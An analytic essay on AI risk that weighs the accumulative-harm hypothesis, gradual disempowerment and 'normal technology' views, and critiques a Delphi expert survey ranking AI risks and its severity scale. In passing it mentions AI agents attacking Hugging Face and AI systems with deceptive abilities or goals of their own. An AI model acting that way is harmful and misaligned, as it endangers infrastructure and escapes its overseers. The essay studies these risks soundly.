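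### A "perfect storm" in 2040

In a thought experiment, Kasirzadeh imagines harms combining like this worldwide. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the harms involved: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040, AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company, and mirrors and refrigerators are online. Personalised propaganda and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings and images) have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices, first to steal identities and later to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

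In this scenario, democracies watch their citizens much as autocracies do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments planned a basic income for everyone, but companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.

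Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and the crisis develops in stages:

1. Billions of people lose power, and financial markets that were already unstable collapse.
2. Protests and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order.
3. AI systems in healthcare and communications make more errors under the strain, which disrupts the response further.
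4. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that the collapse could be irreversible.

Kasirzadeh means the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast, but it doesn't fit her hypothesis well. She says that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is a large disturbance, and it might cause a catastrophe in a healthy society too. To judge how much the earlier harms contributed, we would have to imagine the same attack without them. Kasirzadeh doesn't make that comparison for the world of 2040, though it is easy to make in the electricity example, where the hospitals stay open with 100 engineers.

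### The argument in five premises

The accumulative argument needs all of these to be true:

1. Social harms from AI recur and persist.
2. They interact, so that one makes another worse.
3. They lower society's capacity to recover from a shock.
4. There is a point past which recovery fails.
5. AI contributes enough to this process to matter.

### Do the harms persist?

Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people repair them. Suppose an electricity company has 100 engineers and loses ten a year. If it hires six a year, it will have 60 after ten years, but if it hires ten, it will still have 100. A long list of harms is therefore poor evidence of accumulation unless someone also measures how fast people repair them.

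Some AI harms seem to persist. The employment gap for young Americans in exposed occupations kept widening between 2025 and 2026, and most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues followed survived peer review. Other harms fade or change direction. AI's effect on opinions mostly faded in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and racial bias changed direction in hiring tests that used names. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries but assumes that society becomes more fragile overall.

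### Do they make each other worse?

Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance. Harm has spread from one part of society to another before. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence both government policy and public attitudes. There is much less evidence that AI harms amplify one another, since most studies measure one harm at a time.

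Harms can also provoke a response that limits them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including feedback that worsens harms but leaving out feedback that limits them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. These revolts had little lasting effect, but workers today may be better placed to organise, since many of those whose jobs are threatened are highly skilled. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. If job losses lead workers to organise and win protection, those losses help to limit other harms.

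This criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does mention feedback that limits a crisis but expects it to weaken as damage builds up. Resistance can also destabilise a society. Jedlička considers it plausible that the printing press, which spread the ideas of the Reformation, contributed to the Thirty Years' War. Europe did eventually adapt to printing, but a society can go through a terrible war before it adapts.

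### Do they weaken recovery?

Some kinds of damage leave a society better prepared. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the early internet, when worms (programs that spread on their own between computers) caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The industry responded by paying people to report security flaws, testing software automatically and improving browsers and updates. These changes left computers better defended, though Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful.

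That kind of learning requires someone to notice the damage and have a reason to repair it. Everyone notices when a shopping site goes down, but people who miss out on a benefit or a job because of AI may never find out. The electricity company may not discover that it has too few engineers until the blackout. Harms that are hard to notice are therefore more likely to accumulate than dramatic ones, although dramatic ones get more attention in scenarios.

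There is little direct evidence that AI has already reduced any society's capacity to recover. The courts and journals that have to deal with invented citations still function. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks, but AI didn't create that weakness.

### Is there a point of no return?

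A tipping point is a point at which a small change causes a large and sudden one. Researchers have studied tipping points in ecosystems and the climate, and Kasirzadeh argues that societies can have them too. She says that locating the threshold is beyond the scope of her paper. She proposes testing the hypothesis with computer simulations but has not yet run any.

She also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that the world can't recover from them, because economies reopened and scientists in different countries shared the data they needed to develop vaccines. Regions can use the same connections to help each other, unless nearly all of them fail at the same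 time.

Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require a point of no return. The deaths in the hospitals would be a small-scale example, even though the region recovers.

### How much does AI contribute?

A society might grow more fragile for reasons that have little to do with AI. Economists still disagree about whether AI or remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring, and most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had had no effect on employment. Current conditions are very far from a scenario in which automation has eliminated 40% of jobs.

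The attack on Hugging Face and the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra are evidence that AI could cause the shock that sets off a catastrophe. So far, there is less evidence that AI is causing most of the weakening beforehand.

Even a small contribution can matter near a threshold. The electricity company needs 75 engineers to finish the repairs in four days. Dropping from 100 engineers to 80 does the hospitals no harm, but with 74 their generators run out before the repairs are finished. If AI caused only the last of those 26 losses, the harm would not have happened without it, but it also would not have happened without the other 25. Nobody can say how much AI's contribution matters without knowing how close a society is to its threshold.

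### Losing influence without a collapse

People could also lose control of a society that never breaks down. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. A government needs workers to tax, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Companies need customers with money, which most people get from their jobs. If AI does nearly all the work, people may keep their votes but lose the influence that came from being needed.

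The process requires only competition between companies and between countries, as in an AI race. It can happen without a hostile AI or a sudden advance. The obvious remedies can backfire. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, nobody starves, but the government no longer depends on its citizens, who now rely on it for their income.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. The electricity company would have no blackout in either case, but it might sell more and more of its power to data centres that could pay more than households.

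This is why disempowerment differs from collapse. Spare engineers and full fuel tanks protect people against a blackout, but they don't help people who can no longer afford electricity. A government might track repair times and spare capacity to detect a coming collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions to detect disempowerment.

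*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both societal collapse and human disempowerment under "gradual loss of control". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list them separately, which seems better, because a society that is too robust to collapse could still disempower its people. Its robustness might also make the disempowerment harder to reverse.

The best real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, so they have less need to listen to them. Retired people are a partial counterexample, since in many democracies they have a lot of political influence without working. But the governments they vote for still rely on other people's work, so nobody has yet seen whether votes are enough to keep that influence when almost no one's labour is needed.

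It is also uncertain whether labour will lose its importance. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They expect AI to be different because it could replace human thinking in nearly all tasks, whereas earlier machines took over specific tasks.

Jedlička doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that the result would be "global and permanent", because people will resist and countries have different institutions. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers than the United States. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't, and that AI could help governments stop protests before they become effective. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on future capabilities and political choices.

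### Does slow change leave time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to transform society. A new capability has little economic effect until someone turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt to it. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that this long process gives people many opportunities to shape the outcome. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that the transformation will take decades and says that preparations for catastrophic risks are "on track".

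Slow change is a good reason to doubt that 40% of jobs will disappear before anyone can respond. It is a weaker objection to the accumulative hypothesis in general, because that hypothesis also describes slow change, and institutions that are slow to adopt a technology may also be slow to protect people from it. The electricity company had ten years to hire more engineers but did not. The *guide* gives the real example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising it.

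Kapoor and Narayanan recognise much of this. Their main recommendation is to invest in resilience, and their Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls the American government's record on it underwhelming. They also limit their argument about slow adoption to the labour market. A criminal attacking a power grid doesn't have to wait for organisations to change, so the attack could happen long before defences are in place.

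The *guide* repeats their forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. That forecast may already be wrong. The AI system that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is a weak test of whether people will act against their own interests, but the result is some evidence against the forecast.

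Critics also question whether gradual change will stay gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive slowly at first but denies that this makes AI normal. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, several years of rising wages would not be much reassurance. The theory is hard to test because it predicts good years before bad ones, which is a reason to watch labour's share of income as well as wages.

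Slow adoption also doesn't justify ignoring the people AI is already hurting. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that the normal-technology argument doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as misinformation and job displacement.

### Harms that destabilise nothing

The accumulative hypothesis connects some social harms to existential risk, but Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. For example, a summary that calls a job applicant "unsophisticated" because of her dialect demeans her but does not weaken any institution. An analyst who ranked harms by their contribution to collapse would put this one near the bottom or leave it out.

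Valuing harms only for what they might lead to may also leave out victims who are unlikely to cause further trouble. Suppose a ministry's software wrongly cuts off benefits for two groups of 10,000 people each. One group lives in the capital and could organise large protests. The other is scattered across the countryside and has few allies. Both lose the same amount of money and need it equally. A ministry that cared only about stability would help the first group and might ignore the second. It could also ban the protests and help neither. It would care about the victims only as warning signs of unrest, and would stop caring once the unrest was under control.

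A harm can matter both in itself and because it could contribute to a collapse. A doctor who finds that a child has measles treats her because she is ill, and warns her school because the disease could spread. The warning doesn't make her illness less important. Likewise, the ministry owes both groups their money, and the danger of unrest is another reason to act quickly in the capital. Kasirzadeh never claims that social harms matter only as causes of collapse, so her hypothesis is compatible with this.

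The danger is greater in practice than in theory. Kasirzadeh wants a network of regulators to watch for harms that build up across different parts of society. If the regulators recorded only threats to stability, their reports would leave out the second group, even if every regulator believed that those people mattered. They could avoid this by keeping one record of how many people lost their benefits and another of any effect on institutions.

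## Ranking both kinds on one severity scale

A government can keep separate records of social harms and catastrophic risks, but it has to pay for measures against both from one budget. If it can afford either a programme against unfair hiring or a programme against engineered diseases, it needs some way to compare them. Risk analysts usually compare expected harm. They multiply the probability (p) of each possible outcome by its severity (s) and add up the results:

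expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + (p₃ × s₃) + ...

The formula needs a probability for every outcome, and it needs all the severities in the same unit.

### An invented choice

Suppose the hiring programme would prevent 20,000 wrongful job rejections, and the disease programme would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. The disease programme would then prevent 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths. That figure is an average. In 999 cases out of 1,000 there would have been no pandemic anyway, and in the remaining case the programme saves a million lives.

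If the programmes cost the same, the government has to decide how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one death. The break-even point is 20 rejections per death (20,000 ÷ 1,000). Most people would probably say a death is much worse than 20 rejections, which favours the disease programme.

But the chance of the pandemic might be 1 in 100,000. The disease programme would then prevent only 10 expected deaths, and the break-even point would be 2,000 rejections per death. This table shows what an official would choose if she considered one death as bad as 500 wrongful rejections.

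| Chance of the pandemic | Expected deaths | Break-even point | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 rejections per death | Disease programme |
| 1 in 25,000 | 40 | 500 rejections per death | Either |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2,000 rejections per death | Hiring programme |

The official can be certain of her values and still not know what to do, because nobody has the data to distinguish a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unprecedented pandemic from a 1-in-100,000 chance. Another official could accept her probability estimate and choose differently because he uses a different exchange rate between the two kinds of harm. Whether any such rate is morally acceptable is a separate question.

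Expert surveys can provide estimates of how likely each harm is. A severity scale determines how the harms are weighed against each other, often implicitly, because putting two harms on the same level means treating them as equally bad.

### How the Delphi study worked

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used both tools to rank social harms and catastrophic risks together. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and repeating the questions lets experts correct misunderstandings.

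The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 members completed all of them.

The experts assessed the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, which range from discrimination to AI systems with goals of their own. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, between 2025 and 2030. They did this by dividing 100 points among the levels.

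They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid biasing the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

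### One scale for ten areas of harm

To help experts choose a level, Saeri and colleagues described all five levels for ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The table gives shortened descriptions for four of these areas.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
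|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
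| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts were supposed to rate it at the highest level that any one type reached. A risk that does substantial damage in all ten areas therefore gets the same level as a risk that does so in only one.

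Saeri and colleagues adapted the scale from two earlier works. Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase wrote the first, a 2023 framework for describing harm from AI, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The second is *Harm Severity Scales* (2024) by Simon Mylius, who also co-wrote the Delphi paper. Saeri and colleagues then tested the scale with six experts, who thought aloud as they used it. The experts found the original $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss too low. Cybercrime already costs more than that each year, so the team raised the threshold to $100 billion.

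The new threshold left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so an expert who expects a loss of $50 billion, for example, has to round it up or down. Saeri and colleagues didn't add a sixth level because they thought it would make the survey harder to complete without making it much more precise.

A bigger problem is that the scale contains exchange rates between lives and money that nobody chose deliberately. At the lower end of level 3, one casualty is equivalent to a loss of $1 million. At the lower end of level 5, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, so the implied price of a life is a tenth as high in the worst disasters.

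The result is even stranger for job loss. If two million people each lose a year's pay of $50,000, the total loss is $100 billion, enough for level 5. Two years of lost pay then count as much as one death. An expert might not read the scale this way, because the description of a catastrophic financial loss also includes "economic collapse", and $100 billion is only about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. But experts could give very different probabilities for the same future depending on whether they follow the dollar figure or the wording.

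The same severity level can cover very different harms. In the invented choice, if each of the 20,000 wrongful rejections cost the applicant $10,000, the total would be $200 million, which is level 4. A pandemic that killed exactly one million people would also be level 4.

Saeri and colleagues doubt that their levels are equivalent. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, and say that agreeing on a better scale would require a separate Delphi study. They still had good reason to use common levels, because without them each expert would have had to invent a way to compare a privacy breach with a cyberattack, and readers would not have known what each expert meant by "catastrophic".

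### The results

To calculate mean severity, the researchers number the levels from 1 to 5 and weight each number by its probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. The five levels contribute 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25 points, which add up to a mean severity of 2.55.

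These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column shows how many panel members claimed expertise in each.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
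| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that an AI system has abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or goals of its own. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. "Competitive dynamics" refers to the AI race.

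Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The list of the most severe risks includes both social harms and catastrophic risks. False information and the unfair distribution of benefits, which is part of power centralization, both appear in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of social harms.

Inequality and unemployment had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe in both scenarios. Discrimination was not in the top five, so its mean severity was no higher than 3.44. One expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm, citing biased systems for hiring, credit and healthcare. Those estimates give a mean severity of 3.3, close to the top of the table, even though the expert assigned no chance of catastrophe.

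In the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe:

- dangerous capabilities (12%);
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%);
- environmental harm (12%);
- inequality and unemployment (11%);
- power centralization (11%).

The chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about ten points to 7%, and the chance from AI systems pursuing their own goals fell by eight points to 9%. The chance from discrimination ended up between 5% and 10%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives 7% for false information.

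Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting figure has further to fall, so the figures don't establish that mitigation works best against the AI race. The experts may also have had existing measures in mind. The study can't separate these explanations.

### How firm is the order?

The first- and fifth-ranked risks differ by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. An expert can raise a risk's mean by that much by moving five of the 100 points up one level. With differences this small, it makes little sense to say that dangerous capabilities are a more severe risk than power centralization.

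The order also depends on the measure, so a government worried about the worst outcomes would rank the risks differently from one worried about typical outcomes. Competitive dynamics tie for first by mean severity but come fourth among these five by chance of catastrophe. Environmental harm isn't in the top five by mean severity, but PPC Land gives it a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, compared with 12.8% for false information.

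Different people rated each risk, which makes the comparison weaker still. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Specialists may be especially worried about the danger they study, and some groups of specialists may be more pessimistic than others. If the experts on false information had rated it just 0.1 higher on average, it would have moved from fifth place to first.

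Each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but only 20th by mean severity.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Experts may have voted for dangers that get a lot of attention outside their own field, or they may care about harms that the scale doesn't capture well. The second seems plausible for overreliance. Saeri and colleagues define it to include emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but none of the ten areas deals directly with loneliness. An expert who fears that millions of people will replace their friends with chatbots has no clear level to choose.

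The same problem affects the rating for the welfare of AI systems, one of the 24 risks, because the scale has no area for harm to an AI. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warn that its low rating does not mean it was judged unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

### What did the experts count?

The question did not make clear whether experts should consider a single event or add up many small losses over five years. The choice matters a great deal for social harms. One expert expected that even with mitigation it would be hard to keep losses from discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years, losses at that rate would total $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe, although no single employer or applicant would have experienced anything like one.

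Small losses also add up quickly to reach the lower levels of the scale. PPC Land quotes a panel member who called the question about unemployment "severely flawed". In the panel member's example, 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 a year spend a year out of work because of AI. Together they lose $10 million, which counts as substantial harm even if everyone else is better off. Twenty such designers would be enough to reach that level. A high probability of "substantial" harm from unemployment is therefore almost guaranteed and is of little use to a government.

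Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function, and some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients. These patients are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. If they would have gone without any test, the formula may have caused fewer deaths than it first appears.

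In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo similarly wondered how much the probabilities across the whole study would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If the answer is "not much", people may be associating AI with existing dangers because it is becoming part of everything. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 15% chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by 2030, and that attackers would use AI in any such attack. The survey would record 15%, even if the chance would have been 14% without AI and AI therefore added only one percentage point.

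The figures for different risks also overlap. If a company racing its rivals releases an unsafe model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers advise against this kind of calculation.

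### Experts and forecasters

Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournament estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own panel's highest figure, 21.5%, is about 60 times the top of that range.

Much of the gap could come from the definitions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths. In the Delphi study, just over a million deaths, a large financial loss or a collapse of democracy would each qualify. An expert could, without contradiction, give a 20% chance to an event that meets the wider definition and a 0.1% chance to one that meets the narrower definition.

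The experts may also be too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Their panel may be more worried than AI experts in general, since some members nominated themselves, and only about 20% of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. But a forecaster who predicts elections well may know little about biological weapons, and a record on short-term questions is limited evidence of skill at predicting unprecedented events. Finding out how much of the gap comes from pessimism would require asking both groups the same question with the same threshold.

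Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. As evidence, they cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This question isn't a close match either, because its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than theirs and its financial threshold is twice as high.

These doubts matter for the study's strongest claim, that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many established systems for managing risk. For comparison, the study cites dam safety guidelines. Engineers can inspect a dam and study how similar dams failed, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. Still, a government doesn't need an accurate figure to see a problem. If the true chance of a million deaths from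 AI-assisted weapons were 1% over five years instead of 21%, the expected toll would still be 10,000 deaths, which few governments would accept.

The experts also answered in autumn 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Some might give higher figures now, and others might be reassured that the attack caused no reported deaths.

### Risk matrices and wrong orderings

Many organisations rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood on one side and levels of severity on the other. A risk that is likely and severe gets more attention than one that is severe but unlikely. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, because it treats everything within a level as equal.

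Suppose that in a risk matrix, "likely" means a probability of at least 10%, and "severe" means between 100 and a million deaths.

| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Position in the matrix | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 11% | 100 | Likely, severe | 11 |
| Epidemic | 9% | 900,000 | Unlikely, severe | 81,000 |

The blackout gets the higher rating, although the epidemic has more than 7,000 times as many expected deaths. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. This is often true of social harms and catastrophes, since unfair rejections happen every day and a pandemic that kills a million people is rare.

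The Delphi study avoids part of this problem because its experts spread their points across all five levels. It therefore records both a small chance of a catastrophe and a large chance of something milder, which a single cell in a matrix can't do.

However, mean severity brings the problem back, because it treats the five levels as equal steps. Going from level 3 to level 5 adds only two points, but the number of deaths can rise from 99 to more than a million. Suppose a faulty medical chatbot is certain to kill 50 people, which gives it a mean severity of 3. Suppose an engineered disease has a 40% chance of killing two million people and a 60% chance of doing nothing, which gives it a mean severity of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. The chatbot ranks higher, even though its expected death toll is 50 and the disease's is 800,000.

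MIT FutureTech also publishes a chart that plots each risk by its mean severity and its probability of at least substantial harm, and describes the upper right corner as needing "immediate attention". The chart doesn't correct the error, because both measures come from the same five percentages. The chatbot would score 3 and 100%, and the disease 2.6 and 40%, so the chatbot would look worse on both.

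A few extreme answers can't dominate mean severity the way they can dominate expected deaths. If one expert in a group of 100 gives human extinction a 1% chance, that answer alone adds 800,000 to the group's average number of expected deaths (1% of 8 billion people, divided by 100), while barely changing its mean severity. This makes mean severity a sensible way to describe typical opinion on a panel like this one, whose members disagreed most about catastrophes. But it gives too little weight to the outcomes that make catastrophic risks worth worrying about.

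### What the survey can be used for

The results are most useful for comparisons that don't depend on the exact order of the 24 risks. The experts rated each risk under both scenarios, and differences between panels and between areas of harm matter less when comparing the two ratings for a single risk. The experts expected cost-effective measures to make every risk less severe, including those where powerful actors have strong reasons to resist such measures. This is evidence against giving up on reducing any of the risks, though it doesn't show which measures would work.

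The panel's written reasons may be more valuable than its percentages. A regulator learns little from the mean severity of discrimination alone, but she can investigate one expert's claim that many developers simply switch on a cloud provider's bias detection and trust it to work. The disagreements also help her decide what kind of work to commission. Saeri and colleagues found that disagreements about who is vulnerable were mainly factual, so better data could settle them, while disagreements about who is responsible came mainly from the experts' values.

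Some of the study's clearest results concern vulnerability and responsibility rather than severity. The experts rated users and other people affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This applied to social harms as well as catastrophic risks, so a regulator could act on it without deciding which kind is worse. One expert disagreed, comparing AI to a knife and arguing that manufacturers would end up making only blunt knives if the law held them more responsible than users.

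The survey isn't enough to decide how a government should divide its budget, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask what measures would cost or how well they would work. Either could change which risk should come first. Suppose one risk causes ten times as much expected harm as another, but $1 million would reduce the larger risk by 0.1% and the smaller one by 5%. Spending the money on the smaller risk would prevent five times as much harm.

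A future survey could help more by asking respondents to estimate each type of harm in its own unit: how many people AI will kill, how many it will wrongly deny a job, and how much money they will lose. It could also ask what the figures would be without AI. The official choosing between the hiring and disease programmes could then apply her own exchange rate between the harms, and anyone who disagreed could try another rate and see whether the ranking changed.

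## Moral arguments about weighing many smaller harms against a catastrophe

An official who decides that one death is as bad as 500 wrongful job rejections assumes she may add up harms to different people and trade one total against another. Some philosophers argue that this method, applied consistently, makes preventing extinction more important than almost anything else. Others argue that some harms should never enter the sum, or that no exact number of one harm equals another. These views support different choices between a hiring programme that prevents 20,000 wrongful rejections and a disease programme that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic killing a million people.

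### The argument from future lives

Nick Bostrom's 2013 case for putting existential risk first depends on four premises:

1. If humanity survives, the future could contain a vast number of good lives.
2. A future life counts as much as a present one, so it is a great loss if those lives never begin.
3. The value of an action is its expected value, however small the probabilities.
4. People today can lower the probability of an existential catastrophe.

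In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) sets out Bostrom's calculation of the lives saved by slightly reducing existential risk. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, the future holds 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. Lowering the probability of losing those lives by one-millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) then saves an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. Bostrom calls this scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

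If the disease programme also lowered the chance of extinction by that tiny amount, the 100 million lives would far outweigh both the 1,000 expected deaths and the 20,000 rejections, so the official would hardly need an exchange rate between deaths and rejections.

People who think there is no moral reason to bring happy people into existence will reject the second premise. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead defends the priority of existential risk but says it is highly sensitive to this and other ethical questions, including whether to discount future benefits and whether to maximise expected value in a one-off gamble with low probability and high stakes.

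Someone can accept all four premises without putting existential risk first. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that people can also shape the distant future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. On that view, a social harm that became permanent could matter for the same reason that extinction does.

### A version that counts only people alive now

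In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley drop the second premise. They point out that many people don't regard the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. They add that the argument from future lives goes too far, because it would require governments to impose extreme costs on people today for minuscule reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept.

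Shulman and Thornley's replacement argument needs only three premises: a global catastrophe could kill most people now alive, governments can lower the risk at a reasonable cost, and governments should fund measures whose benefits to their own citizens exceed the costs. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since 5 billion is about five-ninths of the world's population, each American has about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, which they say is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

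Ord's figures are judgements rather than measurements, and the figure for AI is the most speculative. But the argument would still hold if the true risk were a tenth as high, because that would be about as large as the risk from cars, which governments spend a lot of money to reduce.

This version weighs catastrophes against other problems by the same standards, so it cannot guarantee that catastrophes come first. The official's choice between the two programmes would still depend on how likely the pandemic is.

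### Does a higher risk strengthen the case?

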